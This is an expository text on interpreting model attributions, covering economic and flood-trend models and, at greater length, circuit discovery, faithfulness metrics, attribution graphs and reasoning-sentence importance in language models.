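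The lasso's two largest weights probably reflect arithmetic more than economics. Unit labour cost is pay divided by output, so growth in pay minus growth in unit labour cost is roughly growth in output. That would explain why the two weights are almost equal and opposite. GDP measured by income is also the sum of pay, operating surplus and taxes less subsidies, so a high score for any of them is not evidence that it drives growth.

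Other changes match what economists would expect. In partial least squares regression, a method that combines correlated variables, air passenger arrivals ranked seventh in importance before COVID and first afterwards. Air travel had collapsed and then recovered along with the economy.

But the top-ranked variable stayed the same across all three periods in five of the nine models and changed in the other four. Attolico's accuracy comparison retained six models, but not the random forest, which had shifted heavily to air cargo. Two of the six, the lasso and the GRU, ranked the variables differently but had similar accuracy after 2020, with typical errors 49% and 45% of those of a simple benchmark.

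Attolico charts importance quarter by quarter for only one variable, industrial production in the GRU, and describes it as reacting to the pandemic. The averages for the three periods differ little relative to their 95% intervals, which are 0.2 to 0.47 wide. A rise and a fall within 2020 could cancel in the average, but a chart of one variable cannot show whether the ranking changed from quarter to quarter. Leaving out 2020 hardly affects the overall scores, because only four of the 26 quarters fall in that year. Those four quarters all belong to the same crisis, so they cannot show which variables would matter in a banking crisis or a trade war.

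### From a model's reliance to a claim about the world

Jiang and colleagues point out that integrated gradients measure how important an input is to the model, which may differ from its importance in the real world. Sunlight helps to melt snow, for example, but if it were added to their networks, it might receive a low importance score because it is strongly correlated with day length.

The flood trends cannot come from retraining, because the same ten networks explain every flood in a catchment. However, the networks have no input for the year. If new roads and drains made a river respond faster to rain after 1990, the networks could learn only a compromise between the old and new responses. The trends therefore reflect changes in the weather before floods and would largely miss changes in the land.

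The Singapore models have the opposite problem. Attolico retrained them as new quarters arrived, so models used after 2020 had learned from the crisis. If air cargo and GDP fell and recovered together in 2020 and 2021, a random forest could rely on cargo in 2022 even if the link between them was no stronger by then than in 2018. Running the 2019 and 2022 models on each other's data, as in the earlier hospital example, would help show how much of the change came from retraining.

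Evidence can support a claim about the world if it is independent of the model. Jiang and colleagues compared the flood trends in five regions with changes in measured rain and temperature, and the two mostly agreed. But rain and temperature were also the networks' inputs, and the researchers had chosen regions and catchments that already showed clear trends. Comparing the flood trends with measurements of snow depth or soil moisture would be a stronger test.

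Jiang and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 study by Kemter and colleagues, who classified floods with fixed rules instead of a neural network. That study partly supports their results. It also found that snowmelt floods declined, by 1.65 percentage points per decade. But it found that wet-soil floods increased by 1.55 points per decade, whereas Jiang and colleagues found a slight decrease that was not statistically significant. The two studies cover different regions and define wet-soil floods differently, so the decline in snowmelt floods is the better-supported finding.

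Barnes and colleagues state that relevance maps alone do not establish causes in the weather forecasts. Tropical clouds might affect the Atlantic, or something else might affect both. Decades of physical research help settle the question for El Niño and the Madden–Julian oscillation. To test the possible new pattern, researchers could change the tropical clouds in a climate simulation and check whether the Atlantic circulation responds three weeks later.

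## Language models: averaging over prompts and over token positions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its time axis is token position. Researchers often want to know which parts of the network, as well as which tokens, contributed to a prediction. They usually average these contributions over many prompts (the texts that the model continues) and over all positions in each prompt.

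### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. It consists of components and the connections between them, called edges. The main components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately.

One much-studied task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To score an edge, researchers run the model on this prompt but give that edge the value it had on a similar prompt with unrelated names. They then measure the change in

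M = model's score for "Mary" − model's score for "John"

A large model has too many edges to test one at a time, so edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. A later version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. Researchers average each edge's scores over hundreds of prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

To check the circuit, they disable everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness:

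faithfulness = M with only the circuit working / M of the full model

A value of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for "Mary". Some papers first subtract the value that M has when the whole network is disabled.

### One score for every position

Automatic methods commonly add up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two resulting errors, which these invented scores illustrate:

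| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Edge A has the strongest effect at any single position but the lowest sum, because its positive and negative effects cancel. Edge B outranks edge C because it has a small effect at every position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the "Mary" task. When they prevented cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed. When they ranked edges by their largest score at any position instead of the sum of absolute scores, 17.5% changed. Using different prompts with the same ranking method changed only about 4%.

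Summing over token positions also hides the order in which a model's components act. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a circuit that finds which object is in a given box. One group of attention heads acts where the text first names the box, another where the question names it, and two more at the last token. Each later group depends on information from the one before it.

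Haklay and colleagues propose a method that scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions. They tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position even if the model needs it at only one.

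Prompts of different lengths need aligning first, since "war" may be one token and "Black Plague" several. A schema divides every prompt into labelled spans, such as the event, the starting year and the final word. The score of an edge from span s₁ to span s₂ is then

average over prompts of Σ g(i, j)

where the sum runs over every token i in s₁ and j in s₂, and g is the edge's score between those two tokens. This is like aligning hospital records on an alarm instead of on the clock.

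A language model can write the schemas. Its first schema for the war prompts put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When Haklay and colleagues also gave the model information about which tokens had large gradients, it separated "17" from "41", as human experts had. Across three tasks, circuits from these improved schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas, and much smaller than circuits that don't distinguish between token positions.

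The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate circuits. The formula still adds positive and negative scores within a span and across prompts, so they can cancel.

Looking at positions one at a time can also miss effects. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the attention heads in layer 18 did not stand out at any single position in a map focused on the end of the prompt. But changing the layer's output at all 34 positions together had a large effect, probably because several small contributions added up.

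### Faithful on average

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a well-known circuit for the "Mary" task. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. The score varied widely between individual prompts and reached tens of thousands of percent on a few. Miller and colleagues warn that a circuit can look good on average because very high and very low scores balance out.

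They also found that the average depends on the order of the calculation. Two invented prompts show why:

| Prompt | M, full model | M, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 900% |

Averaging M before calculating faithfulness gives 2.05 for both the model and the circuit, so faithfulness is 100%. Averaging the two faithfulness percentages instead gives 490%. The circuit's discoverers used the first calculation. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

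The circuit differs from the model by 0.8 on both prompts. The second score is extreme only because the model's preference for "Mary" is so weak. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that this explains most of the extreme scores. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's own effect was weak. The extreme scores also appeared when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause.

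They call this variation "largely benign", which seems right for the extreme scores. But the 100% in the example is also misleading, because the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Reporting the typical size of the gap, which is 0.8 here, would avoid both problems.

Circuits also change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this variation to EAP-IG, which multiplies an edge's total change by its average gradient. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path from one prompt to the other and then stays there. If the gradient is 2 in the first half and 10 in the second, EAP-IG scores the edge 1 × 6 = 6. Their method multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value at that step, which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 2. The circuits it found were at least as stable across samples as those from EAP-IG, and often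 more stable.

### One task, several circuits

More seriously, the model may use different circuits for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Since people can word a task in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for it.

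Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a high faithfulness score would not reveal such a mixture. They deliberately combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and averaged the edge scores over both. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
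|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. But 55% of its edges came only from the box circuit and 15% only from the addition circuit, so it was largely two circuits put together.

They then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

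However, circuits with different edges can use the same method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 circuits, found in five models, for copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in structure but mostly worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The results of Rai and colleagues also show that edge overlap is a poor predictor of whether two circuits work on each other's prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Testing a circuit on other prompts is therefore better evidence than counting shared edges, and by that test completely separate circuits within a task were rare.

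Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by their edge scores before averaging. Their clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. The clusters' circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in four of those seven pairs, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

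*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids averaging scores by finding a circuit for each prompt and keeping the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits. If a model uses one circuit for 90% of prompts and another for 10%, a 50% threshold would keep only the common circuit, while a 5% threshold would keep the components of both without separating them.

### Attribution graphs

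Another approach is to explain one prompt in detail. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, which are like the units of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they correct the imitation's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed, so its output matches the model's exactly. The influence of feature s on feature t is then

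edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of edges, so software removes those with little influence on the output.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for their first letter, and these letter features lead to "DAG". The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for each word in the real model, which weakened the features for that word's first letter.

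The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. For example, when a model correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how it recognised the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graph "essentially useless".

### From one prompt to many

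The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they might seem to offer a global explanation. But many large weights connect features that are never active together and therefore have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues adjust for this with

adjusted weight(i → j) = weight(i → j) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where a is a feature's activation and E is an average over a large set of texts. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes meaningless connections but also some important ones. If one feature's job is to switch another off, the two will rarely be active together, so the adjusted weight will be close to zero.

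The approach worked best on a narrow task, addition. When the researchers kept only the features active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for answers that end in 5. Outside such cases, they found global connections hard to understand. They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so a claim about how the model produces that word would need to combine several features.

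Researchers have usually grouped related features by hand, which limits how many graphs they can compare. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group them instead. On questions that require an intermediate fact, it found a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model pick out interesting ones for people to review.

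*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for different phrasings of the same fact. It adds up each feature's scores over token positions, because the positions differ between phrasings, and then calculates

pooled score = ( average of scoreᵖ )^(1/p)

The choice of p determines whether the result favours features that recur or features that matter a great deal once:

| Scores for four phrasings | p = ½ | p = 1, plain average | p = 2 |
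|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

The plain average does not distinguish these two features, but the scores for p = ½ and p = 2 together do. The method discards features that change in opposite directions for different phrasings. This prevents cancellation, but it would also remove a feature whose role really depends on the wording.

### Scoring the sentences of written reasoning

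Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence can affect everything that follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a sentence by having the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they keep only continuations that replace the sentence with one of a different meaning. The score is the KL divergence, the measure that FIT uses, between the two sets of final answers:

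importance = KL( answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it )

Suppose that without a given sentence, 30% of continuations reach the right answer and 70% reach one particular wrong answer, and that with the sentence, 80% reach the right answer and 20% reach the same wrong one. The sentence's importance score is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58. If the sentence instead lowered accuracy from 80% to 30%, the score would be 0.53, so the score alone does not show whether a sentence helped.

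The experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first headed towards the wrong answer, 20, and its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and accuracy rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence would have missed this rise, because at that point the model had not yet done the calculation.

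With resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt scored higher on average than calculations. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations scored highest. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) also found that calculations mattered most, based on how much hiding parts of the reasoning lowered the probability of the answer. The results probably differ because resampling lets a plan change all the later text, while hiding a plan has little effect if the calculations that followed from it remain.

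Resampling can still underrate a sentence if the model soon writes the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter score that counts only continuations where the idea never reappears. Redundancy also affects simple deletion. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could often recover the right answer from other steps after the researchers changed an important one.

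A step's importance score also depends on how difficult the problem is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from whichever step it restarts. Resampling would give every step a score near zero, even if the model could not have answered without writing any steps. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence can more easily change the answer. Their averages for plans and calculations may therefore not hold for problems that the model nearly always solves.
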